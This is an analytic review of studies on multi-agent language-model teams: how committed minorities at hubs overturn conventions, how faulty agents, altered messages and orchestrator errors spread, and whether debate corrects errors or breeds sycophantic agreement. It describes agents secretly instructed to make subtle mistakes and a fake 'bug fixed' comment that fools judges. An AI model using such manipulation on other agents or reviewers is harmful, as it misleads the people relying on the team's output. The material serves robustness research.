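For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, populations agreed fastest when fully connected and slowest on the regular network, where agreement on one word pair took 12 times as long. The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "tall" won nearly every run in the fully connected population, but "short" won nearly every run on the regular network.

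The network could also determine whether agents agreed. Large populations of Llama agents never reached consensus on "young" or "old" when fully connected, but always did in the regular and nearly even networks. The agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled all links before each meeting, so it depended on agents meeting the same few partners repeatedly.

### How many stubborn agents can overturn a convention?

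In a second set of simulations, the population starts in full agreement on one word. A committed minority always produces the other word, whatever its partners do. The critical share is the smallest minority share that converts the population in at least half of 200 runs. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10% to 40% for this share.

Passaro and colleagues placed the minority at the hubs, at random, or at the agents with the fewest links. The table gives the median critical share over all models and word pairs.

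| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the uneven network, a minority of 260 agents out of 10,000 was enough when placed at the hubs, compared with 1,600 when placed at random and almost 3,500 when placed at the edge. In every condition, the minority required at the hubs was the smallest or tied for smallest.

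A rough calculation suggests that these results mostly reflect how often the committed agents take part. Their share of all turns in the game is

$$\text{share of turns} = \text{share of agents} \times \frac{\text{their average number of links}}{\text{average number of links in the network}}$$

The top 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, so a minority of 2.6% at the hubs takes about $0.026 \times 55/8.6 \approx 17\%$ of the turns. A minority of 34.9% at the edge, with about four links each, takes $0.349 \times 4.1/8.6 \approx 17\%$. A random 16% of agents takes 16%. In all three positions, the convention falls when the other word makes up about a sixth of what agents produce at the start. The match is approximate, since each median combines many conditions, but it implies that a hub is dangerous here because it takes part so often, not because it is more persuasive.

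### Why well-mixed tests can overstate robustness

Every agent in a well-mixed population has the same number of links, so a test on such a population can't show that a few well-placed agents would be enough. For most of the models, it also overestimates the critical share for agents placed at random. The next table shows the median critical shares for random placement. The "preferred" word is the one the fully connected population tends to choose by itself.

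| Model | Word to overturn | Fully connected | Uneven | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | preferred | 16.6% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | other | 10.2% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | preferred | 28.8% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | other | 26.2% | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | preferred | 43.5% | 37.1% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | other | 23.0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | preferred | 23.7% | 25.6% | 30.7% |
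| Llama 3.1 70B | other | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

For Phi-4, an attacker needs less than half as many agents on the regular network as a well-mixed test would suggest. A plausible explanation is that an agent with four partners, two of them committed, hears the new word in half of its meetings, so it can switch early and then help convert its other partners.

Three of the eight rows break the pattern. For Llama's preferred word, the order reverses, and the fully connected population is the easiest to overturn. For QwQ's preferred word, the networks differ but in no consistent order. Llama's less preferred words are so easy to overturn that the network makes no significant difference. For six of the nine word pairs tested in that direction, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the population.

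A model's bias can outweigh both the structure of the network and the position of the committed agents. With QwQ and the pair "young" and "old", the critical share of committed agents in a fully connected population is 99.2% in one direction and 0.3% in the other. Placing the committed agents at the hubs of the uneven network lowers the 99.2% only to 97.7%. In some Llama populations, the initial agreement on "her" or "short" collapsed without any committed agents.

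### From 10,000 agents to a team of five

The percentages don't carry over to a team of five, where one agent is already 20% of the population. Shares of turns carry over slightly better. If a five-agent star played the naming game, the hub would take part in every meeting and produce half of all the words, while each worker would produce an eighth. A stubborn hub's share would therefore be far above a sixth, and a stubborn worker's somewhat below it. This is only an analogy, but it is broadly consistent with the results from CrewAI and LangGraph.

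The difference in task is a larger obstacle to applying the game's results to the report writers. In the game, neither "tall" nor "short" is correct, and agents earn points only by matching. The report writers can look up the growth rate in the trade association's table, so a few agents that insist on 14% should find it harder to persuade the others. The game is a better guide to matters that a team settles by agreement, such as which products count as home batteries or whether a failing test is safe to ignore.

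Committed agents also differ from agents that have made an honest mistake. An agent that misread a row may correct the figure when another agent objects, while one with a false notice in its standing instructions may keep repeating it. But hubs in the naming game have no authority, whereas an orchestrator's messages are instructions, so the simulations could understate its influence.

Larger systems more closely resemble the simulated networks. Passaro and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social platform where hundreds of thousands of agents interact in a highly hierarchical pattern. Hubs can also form without anyone designing them, as when some agents coordinated others in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

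### When the task has a right answer

Experiments on factual and programming tasks confirm that position matters, but they measure damage to the final answer instead of coverage. Yu and colleagues gave teams of Qwen models questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They put a factual error either in the task input that all agents share or in one agent's input. Averaged over six kinds of workflow, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

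When an orchestrator misstates the task to all its workers, the failure resembles the shared error. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a typical hub failure, because the workers may still have correct sources of their own. The effect of the shared error also depended on the workflow. With the same 14-billion-parameter model, it cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a flat group but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback rounds.

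In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) inserted faults at each step of more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming. They changed an agent's instructions, removed part of its context, or replaced its output. Faults did the most harm at the last step and the second most at the first. They did the least harm in between, where later agents could often correct them. Steps with many incoming links were more vulnerable, but the number of outgoing links, which is the number of agents that read a step's output, made little or no difference.

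This is consistent with the hub injection results, because an agent with many readers can spread an error quickly, but those readers may still fix it before the final answer. A fault in the orchestrator of a star is still harmful by Ro and colleagues' measure too, because the orchestrator divides up the task, reads every worker's report, and usually writes the final answer.

### The hub as weak point and checkpoint

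Hubs also account for many failures that were not deliberately introduced. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four systems in which GPT-4o directed two to four workers, and sorted the failed tasks by hand. They attributed 67.7% of the failures to how the orchestrator planned or assigned work and 32.3% to how the workers used tools. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79%, in a system that retrieved information from several sources, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 20% of the failures it examined in another system, CaptainAgent, to a manager that gave its group the wrong task.

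The orchestrator accounts for a large share of failures partly because it handles workers' errors. Zhu and colleagues found that it sometimes noticed a worker's faulty response and revised the plan. Each correction gives the orchestrator more to read and decide, so a worker's error can end as a planning failure. Counting failures at the orchestrator therefore overstates how many errors start there and omits the worker errors it repaired.

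Kim and colleagues report a strong benefit from this repair work. They estimate an error amplification factor of 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, 7.8 for flat groups, and 17.2 for independent agents whose answers a program joins without comparing them. They attribute the benefit to the orchestrator, which reviews the workers' output before combining it.

However, the amplification factor measures extra work from coordination failures, estimated from the text in execution logs. It doesn't count wrong answers. Teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The factor also didn't significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of coordination. The evidence that orchestrators catch errors is therefore much weaker than the contrast between 4.4 and 17.2 suggests.

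An orchestrator can also have the right information and fail to use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined failed runs of Magentic-One, another system with an orchestrator. In 90% of them, the run contained evidence contradicting the error, but the team never used it.

The hub is still a convenient place for a check. In a star, every message begins or ends at the orchestrator, so one checker there can read them all. A flat group has no such point. The checker should be separate from the orchestrator and have its own access to the sources, since an orchestrator that has accepted the 14% is less likely to catch the error. If the budget covers only a few checks, Ro and colleagues recommend checking the last step first, then the first step, and then the steps with the most incoming links.

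## Which structures keep working when messages or members fail?

A team can survive a fault if an agent further along can compare the faulty answer with another or get the missing information elsewhere. Most chains allow neither, and neither do some teams that researchers call hierarchical or flat. As a result, three studies comparing structures seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues found that hierarchies lost the least performance and chains the most. Zhou and colleagues found that a hierarchy failed as often as a chain, and that a "flat" workflow did far better than both. Kim and colleagues found that errors grow least in teams with an orchestrator and most among agents that work independently.

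The studies looked at different kinds of trouble, and their headline figures measure different things.

| Study | What goes wrong | Models | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent makes deliberate mistakes | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Scores fall by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat groups and 23.7 in chains |
| Zhou and colleagues | One message goes missing, comes late, or carries old, incomplete or altered content | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.0% of runs succeed in the "flat" workflow, 3.3% in the chain and 3.2% in the hierarchy |
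| Kim and colleagues | Only the agents' ordinary mistakes | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | "Error amplification" of 4.4 with an orchestrator and 17.2 for independent agents |

### One agent that makes mistakes

Huang and colleagues ran six existing frameworks, two for each structure. The chains were MetaGPT, whose five agents work through a software project in turn, and Self-collaboration, which has an analyst, a coder and a tester. The flat groups were Camel, in which a "user" agent instructs an "assistant", and SPP, in which one model plays two to five personas. The hierarchies were MAD, where two debaters argue before a judge, and AgentVerse, where a team of four includes a planner, a solver and a critic.

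In each framework, the researchers made one agent faulty without telling the others, always choosing an agent that does the work itself, such as the coder, the solver or a debater. One method rewrites the agent's standing instructions so that it makes mistakes that are hard to spot. The other leaves the agent unchanged but intercepts its messages and replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 comparisons of two chatbots' answers.

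The headline drops, in points, average four conditions:

| Model and fault | Chains | Flat groups | Hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

The order is the same in every row. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so the sizes of these losses are now mostly of historical interest. But a better model doesn't always reduce them. Chains lost more with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and by far the most when the faulty agent invented its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues think GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make errors that nobody would notice.

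The proposed explanation for the hierarchies' advantage is that the agent at the top receives several versions of the same answer from agents working on the same sub-task. If one debater reports that the battery market grew 14% and the other reports 4%, the judge can detect that at least one of them is wrong. The tester at the end of a chain sees only one version of the code, so it can't make this kind of comparison.

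Part of the measured gap comes from the choice of tasks, though. Faults lowered scores by 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic and about 5 in each of the other two tasks. Two of the frameworks, Self-collaboration and SPP, can only do programming. The published averages are consistent with giving every combination of framework and task equal weight, which makes programming two of the five combinations for chains and for flat groups, but only two of the eight for hierarchies. If all four tasks count equally, the losses in the second row of the table become 14.4, 9.7 and 4.9. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between flat groups and hierarchies is much smaller. Outside programming, the flat framework lost 2.4 points in this condition and the hierarchies lost 1.2.

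The programming results for each framework show how much two teams with the same label can differ. These are the scores with GPT-3.5 and altered messages:

| Framework | Structure | No fault | Code that runs but does the wrong thing | Code with broken syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | chain | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | chain | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
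| SPP | flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | hierarchy | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | hierarchy | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

MetaGPT, a chain, and AgentVerse, a hierarchy, both lost 23.2 points when the code ran but did the wrong thing. Most of the hierarchies' advantage on this task comes from MAD, which lost only 8.5 points. When the code had broken syntax, the chain Self-collaboration lost less than a point, while AgentVerse lost 29. Self-collaboration has an external tool that checks whether the code runs. It can catch broken syntax whatever the agents believe, but it can't detect when a program solves the wrong problem.

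MAD scored higher with syntax errors than with no faults. Huang and colleagues suggest that an obvious mistake can make the other agents demand a correction, which sometimes repairs older errors too. In one Camel run, an agent complained about an inserted bug, and its partner fixed both that bug and one that was already there, which neither had mentioned. Subtle faults do more damage for the same reason. Altering 20% of the lines in 60% of messages cut the average programming score from 64.7 to 47.5. Altering 60% of the lines in 20% of messages, the same share of lines overall, cut it only to 53.8.

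Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller test that removes some of the differences between frameworks. They gave the arithmetic task to a star and a fully connected flat group, each with four GPT-3.5 agents. The star's accuracy fell from 36% to 30% with rewritten instructions and to 28% with altered messages. The flat group's accuracy fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. On 50 questions, the star therefore lost three and four correct answers, and the flat group four and six. The direction agrees with the main result, but a difference of one or two questions is weak evidence.

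The main ranking also applies only to faulty workers, and nobody corrupted MAD's judge. When Huang and colleagues altered the messages of AgentVerse's solver, its arithmetic score fell from 28 to 20, and to 12 when they also altered the planner's messages. A hierarchy is much less robust when the fault is near the top, as in the star frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested.

### One message that goes wrong

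Zhou and colleagues disturbed the messages between honest agents. They built all three workflows in one framework, AutoGen, and ran them on the same 100 tasks with the same three models, which makes their comparison cleaner than one between separately designed products. The tasks involved an online shop, website administration, a discussion forum, software repairs, and office work in a simulated company. The study included more than 29,000 runs.

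Their chain has a verifier between the worker and the decision-maker, and their hierarchy has a supervisor with one worker. Their "flat" workflow is the chain plus a branch that carries the worker's evidence past the verifier, so "bypass workflow" is a clearer name for it.

Zhou and colleagues number the points at which a message can fail. I1 is the original task description, which they left alone because the team can't start without it. The other three are:

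- **I2, the request:** The worker receives its instructions, for example to look up last year's growth in home batteries.
- **I3, the observation:** A tool or website returns a result, such as the trade association's table.
- **I4, the evidence handoff:** The worker sends its finding and the supporting evidence to the verifier or the supervisor.

Whether the structure matters depends on where the failure occurs. This table gives the success rates of DeepSeek V4 Flash on the administrative tasks when one message never arrived, counting only tasks that succeeded without the fault.

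| Missing message | Chain | Hierarchy | Bypass workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2, request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| I3, observation | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| I4, evidence handoff | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |

The two Qwen models showed the same pattern. Across all five task areas, the bypass workflow beat either alternative by about 66.5 percentage points when the handoff was missing and by about 42 points when its content was wrong. At I2 and I3, the difference never exceeded 0.7 points.

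This happens because the bypass begins only after the researcher has produced the evidence. If the researcher never receives the request or never sees the table, neither route carries anything useful. Once the researcher has the right figure and source, the fault can remove one copy while the other still reaches the decision-maker. When the fault was a missing handoff, switching from the chain to the bypass fixed 584 failed runs and caused no successful run to fail.

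In this experiment, the second copy is always clean because the branch takes the evidence before the fault touches it. In a real system, one broken connection or bad conversion step could affect both routes. The bypass workflow depended on the clean copy in a follow-up test, succeeding in all 18 runs when the fault hit only the first handoff and in none of 18 when it hit every route.

The headline figure of 53.0% also depends on the mix of faults. Six kinds went into that average, and five of them struck at I4. A separate comparison used two faults at I4 and three at the earlier points. With equal weights and almost no gain at the earlier points, the average advantage over the chain there is about

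$$\frac{66.5 + 42.3}{5} \approx 22 \text{ points}$$

instead of the roughly 50 points in the headline. A team that mainly loses requests would gain almost nothing from the bypass.

A chain can also recover if it gets another chance to collect the evidence. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 chain and hierarchy runs in which DeepSeek lost an observation during the administrative tasks. In 82, the worker later received another table from the website, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. After a lost handoff, the worker never went back to the website, because it had already finished its search. On the forum, software and office tasks, agents never fetched the evidence again, and losing a request or observation caused all three workflows to fail.

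A second route protects less well against an incomplete message than against a missing one. On the software tasks, the bypass workflow succeeded in 79% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, when the handoff disappeared, but it failed in every run when only part of the handoff arrived. A missing message is easy to notice, but agents may mistake an incomplete one for the whole message. The scoring rule on evidence probably adds to the difference. In one forum run, the answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message without three required pieces of evidence.

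The most harmful type of fault also differs between tasks. In the same bypass workflow, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs, while incomplete evidence caused 53% of shopping runs and 100% of software runs to fail. A single success rate for a structure is therefore weak evidence of how a team would perform with different tasks and faults.

### What can spread between agents that never talk?

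Kim and colleagues conclude that errors cascade unchecked in independent teams, with an error amplification factor of 17.2, and that an orchestrator holds the factor to 4.4. They describe this factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result, but a later, longer version of their study makes clear that it can't be. The January 2026 version covers 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a structure and a set of tasks. The longer version covers 260 configurations and six sets of tasks, and reports the same two factors.

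Both versions compare a single agent with four kinds of team: three independent agents whose results a program joins, a flat group of three that debates for three rounds, an orchestrator that directs three workers for up to five rounds, and a hybrid that adds some messages between the workers. Neither version inserts errors, so the study covers only mistakes the agents make on their own.

Independent agents can't pass errors to one another, but a mistake can still get into the final result when the program combines their work. Agents with the same model and instructions can make the same mistake separately, which looks like an error spreading between them to someone who sees only the results. Three agents also have more opportunities to make a mistake than one.

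None of these explains a factor of 17. If each agent errs with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of three errs is

$$1-(1-p)^3 \le 3p$$

so three agents as reliable as the single one could at most triple the rate. There is also a ceiling on failed tasks. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, and no team can fail more than 100% of the time, so the ratio of failure rates can't exceed 1.9.

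The factor measures extra coordination work, not wrong answers, and the success rates tell a much less dramatic story:

| Structure | Average success rate | Average number of turns | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Flat group | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

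The flat group did slightly better than the team with an orchestrator, despite its higher amplification factor. On financial questions, independent teams had a success rate 57% higher than a single agent's, which would be hard to explain if they multiplied errors in their answers by 17.

The extended study also measured factual errors, which are closer to what most readers would call error growth. Teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The benefit was clearest when agents left out facts they had established earlier, which happened in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, 11.2% in flat groups and 24.1% among independent agents. For accumulated calculation errors, the orchestrator and the flat group tied at 18.3%, and the hybrid did worst at 26.4%. These results suggest that comparing answers helps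 moderately, but they give no reason to prefer an orchestrator to a group of peers in general.

### A second answer or a second route

A second answer protects against a different fault from a second route. Suppose a researcher reports the wrong growth rate with probability $e$. A second researcher answers the same question, and their mistakes are independent. If exactly one of them is right, a judge picks the right answer with probability $j$. The team then gets the growth rate right with probability

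$$(1-e)^2 + 2e(1-e)j$$

With $e = 0.2$, a single researcher is right 80% of the time. Two researchers and a judge with $j = 0.9$ are right about 93% of the time. If the judge picks at random ($j = 0.5$), they are right 80% of the time, no better than one researcher. The gain also shrinks if both researchers tend to misread the same row.

Judges can be easy to fool. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a code comment saying that the bug had been fixed could mislead all six frameworks into accepting the faulty code.

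Now suppose one researcher sends the same note by two routes, each of which loses it with probability 0.1. If the losses are independent, at least one copy arrives 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a single route. The second route doesn't change the researcher's own 20% error rate, because if the researcher mistakenly writes 14%, both copies contain that mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar case by altering the observation at I3, so the worker built its evidence on false information and sent that evidence by both routes. The bypass improved success by no more than 0.3 points. Their hierarchy had no second worker whose answer could expose the fault. This kind of fault is much more like the faulty workers in Huang and colleagues' study than a lost handoff is.

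An altered handoff falls between the two. The second route leaves the decision-maker with one true copy and one false copy, and it has to choose correctly between them. When a message is missing, it has only one version to use. That may be why the gain was about 42 points for altered handoffs and over 66 for missing ones.

These mechanisms predict how some common designs should respond to each fault:

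| Design | The worker's answer is wrong | The worker's message goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Later agents see only the wrong answer | The evidence is gone unless an agent fetches it again |
| Supervisor with one worker | The supervisor sees only the wrong answer | The evidence is gone unless an agent fetches it again |
| Chain with a bypass | Both routes carry the wrong answer | The decision-maker still has a copy |
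| Judge with two workers on the same question | The judge can compare two answers | The judge has one answer left but can't compare it |
| Orchestrator with workers on different questions | The orchestrator has no second answer to the question | One part of the result is missing |

No single study tested all ten combinations. Many coding and research products work like the last row. For example, if one worker studies growth and another studies prices, the orchestrator gets only one answer about growth. The good results for MAD are therefore poor evidence that such a product would also do well, even though both are hierarchies.

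A chain can have either kind of protection without becoming a hierarchy. A reviewer who recalculates the growth rate from the trade association's table supplies a second answer. An editor who receives the original table along with the draft has a second route to the evidence. In both cases, the extra information has to be independent of the fault. Another summary of the researcher's note would add a connection between agents without adding new evidence.

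### Frameworks, tasks and budgets

The structures compared in these studies also differ in ways that have little to do with who reads whose messages. In the main experiment of Huang and colleagues, the frameworks vary in their instructions, tools and number of agents (Camel has two and MetaGPT has five). Huang and colleagues also had to rewrite some instructions so that frameworks could handle tasks outside their original purpose. A poor result for MetaGPT in translation might therefore reflect a weakness of chains, or the difficulty of adapting a framework designed to simulate a software company.

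Zhou and colleagues avoid most of this by building every workflow in AutoGen, but they test only one example of each structure. Their result is strong evidence about this particular bypass, but it can't show how a group of five peers or an orchestrator with four workers would cope with the same lost messages.

The ranking of structures can change with the task, even when the model and tools stay the same. In Kim and colleagues' extended study, an orchestrator raised success by 81% relative to a single agent on financial questions, which divide easily into parts such as revenue, costs and market conditions. On a Minecraft planning task, where every step depends on the previous one, the orchestrator lowered success by 50%. On command-line tasks, it lowered success by 19%, while independent agents scored about 2% higher than a single agent. The study's most reliable pattern was that adding a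 team usually brought little benefit once a single agent's success rate exceeded roughly 45%.

The best structure also varied between models on the same task. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, had identical scores on a general index of ability. On a set of web research questions, an orchestrator and a flat group tied for GPT-5.2, the flat group was best for Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the orchestrator was best for Gemini 3.0 Flash. An equation fitted to the older models had predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three.

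Kim and colleagues gave all structures the same average amount of text to generate, so each agent in a larger team had less room for its own reasoning. But teams with an orchestrator still took more than twice as many turns as independent agents, so their lower rate of omissions could come from the orchestrator's position, the additional turns, or both. A fairer control would give the independent agents the extra turns to check their own work.

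More conversation alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Camel, programming runs that ended in correct code took an average of 8.9 rounds after Huang and colleagues inserted errors, and runs that failed took 11.6. This suggests that the two agents often kept talking without finding the error. The extra rounds may still have helped, since difficult problems take longer and fail more often.

### A better structure or a better model?

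Zhou and colleagues also asked whether a team that fails should change its structure or its model. They used 1,408 faulted cases with results from every combination of three models and three workflows. Switching to the bypass workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed cases, while switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The two sets of rescued cases overlapped by less than 5%.

The choice of model made little difference in the chain and the hierarchy, where between 96.5% and 97.2% of tasks that would otherwise have succeeded failed under a fault. This is unsurprising in a chain that has lost its only evidence, because no model can read a message that never arrives, although a more capable agent might notice the gap and ask for the message again. The choice of model made a considerable difference in the bypass workflow, where some of the evidence survived and the share of failures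 ranged from 36.8% to 61.6% between models.

The same may be true of answers from several workers. Kim and colleagues' extended study included teams that mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, by two to five percentage points on 100 web research questions. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a judge can do little if all the answers it receives are wrong.

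Zhou and colleagues' comparison of structure and model covered only two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the Flash version of DeepSeek V4. It did not include a frontier model, which might be more likely to repeat a search or question an incomplete message. The percentages also do not apply to ordinary reasoning mistakes, because every case in the comparison had a communication fault. If the researcher has the right table but misreads it, a better model may prevent the error, while the bypass will send the wrong figure twice.

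## Does debate correct errors or spread agreement?

Debate corrects some wrong answers but also makes some right answers wrong. When the agents are copies of the same model, a vote without discussion is often about as accurate. Debate helps more when the agents have different information or make different mistakes. It also tends to increase agreement whether or not it improves accuracy, so a human may find it hard to interpret a unanimous answer.

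### A standard debate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the usual debate procedure. Each agent gives a first answer and explains its reasoning. In every later round, it rereads its own answer alongside the other agents' latest answers and reasoning, with instructions to treat their reasoning as additional advice. After the last round, a program selects the most common answer. Some versions use a judge instead of this final vote, including the debate framework whose performance fell so little in the faulty-agent study.

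The argument for debate is that it lets agents examine the reasons for an answer, which a vote ignores. Suppose three of the five report writers say that the battery market grew 14% and two say 4%. A vote picks 14%. In a debate, one of the two can point to the correct row of the trade association's table, and the other three can check it. This works if agents find it easier to check an argument than to find the answer.

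### What a vote achieves without discussion

A vote can be surprisingly accurate. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

The vote therefore gains 14 percentage points over a single agent, and no agent has to read another's work.

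Shared errors reduce this gain. Suppose that on half of all questions the five agents give the same answer because they are copies of one model with the same sources. On those questions the vote is right 70% of the time, like a single agent. The vote's overall accuracy is then $0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.84 = 0.77$, so half the gain is lost.

The gain from voting can almost vanish if the agents find the same questions hard. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. The vote is right 99% of the time on the easy questions but only 16% of the time on the hard ones, or about 72% overall. A larger team would do even worse on the hard questions. Only a procedure that does more than count answers can help with those, so they are the most important test of debate.

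### Does debate beat the vote?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting in teams of five identical agents. The teams answered seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and the rating of chatbot answers. This table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
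| Vote of five agents | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Flat debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Flat debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote was more accurate than debate on average, and longer flat debates did worse than short ones. Much of the gap between the vote and debate came from arithmetic, where the vote reached 99% with Qwen and the two-round flat debate reached 76%. When arithmetic is excluded, the two methods tie at about 73% for Qwen, and the vote leads by 2.5 points for Llama. With a larger Qwen model, the vote and the best debate were within half a point of each other on two of the tasks.

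Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents learn by counting. Suppose an agent's belief consists of ten counts, seven for the right answer and three for a wrong one. It then reads five answers, each right with probability 0.7, so on average 3.5 of them are right. The right answer now has an average of 10.5 counts out of 15, which is still 0.7. The agent may read five right answers in one debate, which raises its belief to 0.8, and two in another, which lowers it to 0.6, but these changes cancel out on average, a property that makes the process a martingale.

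The proof assumes that agents count answers and can't recognise a better argument, so it can't settle whether real agents can recognise one. In the experiments, however, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

Debate can make a team less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority vote before the debate would be right about 84% of the time. If the debate leaves each agent's accuracy at 70% but makes all five give the same answer, the final vote is right only 70% of the time.

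Debate improved when Choi and colleagues made it harder for agents to abandon a right answer. In an idealised test, they locked in each right answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, accuracy in formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% without locking. Locking requires an answer key, so they also tried a practical substitute in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round Qwen average from about 73% to 76%, still just below the plain vote.

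### How agreement replaces correction

A team can start with a correct majority and lose it. For example, three of the five report writers might start with the right growth rate and two with the wrong one.

| Agent | Opening answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Analyst | 14% | **4%** | 14% |
| Writer | **4%** | 14% | 14% |
| Reviewer | **4%** | 14% | 14% |
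| Editor | **4%** | **4%** | 14% |
| Number right | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In round 1, the analyst rechecks the table and corrects its answer, but the writer and the reviewer abandon their correct answers because of the researcher's confident explanation. That leaves three of the five agents favouring 14%, and in round 2 the analyst and the editor give in to this majority. Over the whole debate, agents change from right to wrong four times and from wrong to right once.

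The agents all end up agreeing on 14%, but none of them has found new evidence for it. The writer and the reviewer took the figure from the researcher, and the editor then counted them as two more supporters.

Wynn and colleagues found this pattern in debates among three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten combinations. They compared each team's vote before the debate with its vote after two rounds. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on commonsense questions, for seven on general knowledge and for four on school mathematics. Many of the differences were small. The largest was a fall from 40% to 28% on general knowledge, for a team of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents. Agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent on the team shared it. Telling agents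 they would be rewarded only for correct answers did not help.

Agents would have made some of these changes without any input from other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five agents answered 4,900 questions and then reconsidered 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. Each agent did this in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their reasoning as well. The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. A count of changed answers therefore overstates peer influence unless researchers subtract the changes that agents make by themselves.

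### Sycophantic debaters and judges

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's assigned role. A judge can also be sycophantic if it repeats the most polished or confident argument without checking it.

The debates ran for five rounds and used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the decentralized version, two or three debaters take part as equals. In the centralized version, a Qwen judge picks one of the debaters' answers. These are the results for 1,000 general-knowledge questions, compared with the better of the team's models working alone.

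| Debaters | Single agent | Flat group | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two Qwen and one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% |

The paper's summary says that sycophancy makes teams less accurate than a single agent, but this is true of only some teams. On commonsense questions, flat pairs scored one to five points below the single agent, while the other teams stayed within about a point of it. On general knowledge, three debaters clearly beat one agent. The comparison leaves out a vote among three agents, so some or all of that gain could come from voting rather than debate. Pairs also have a disadvantage unrelated to sycophancy, because two agents who disagree can't form a majority.

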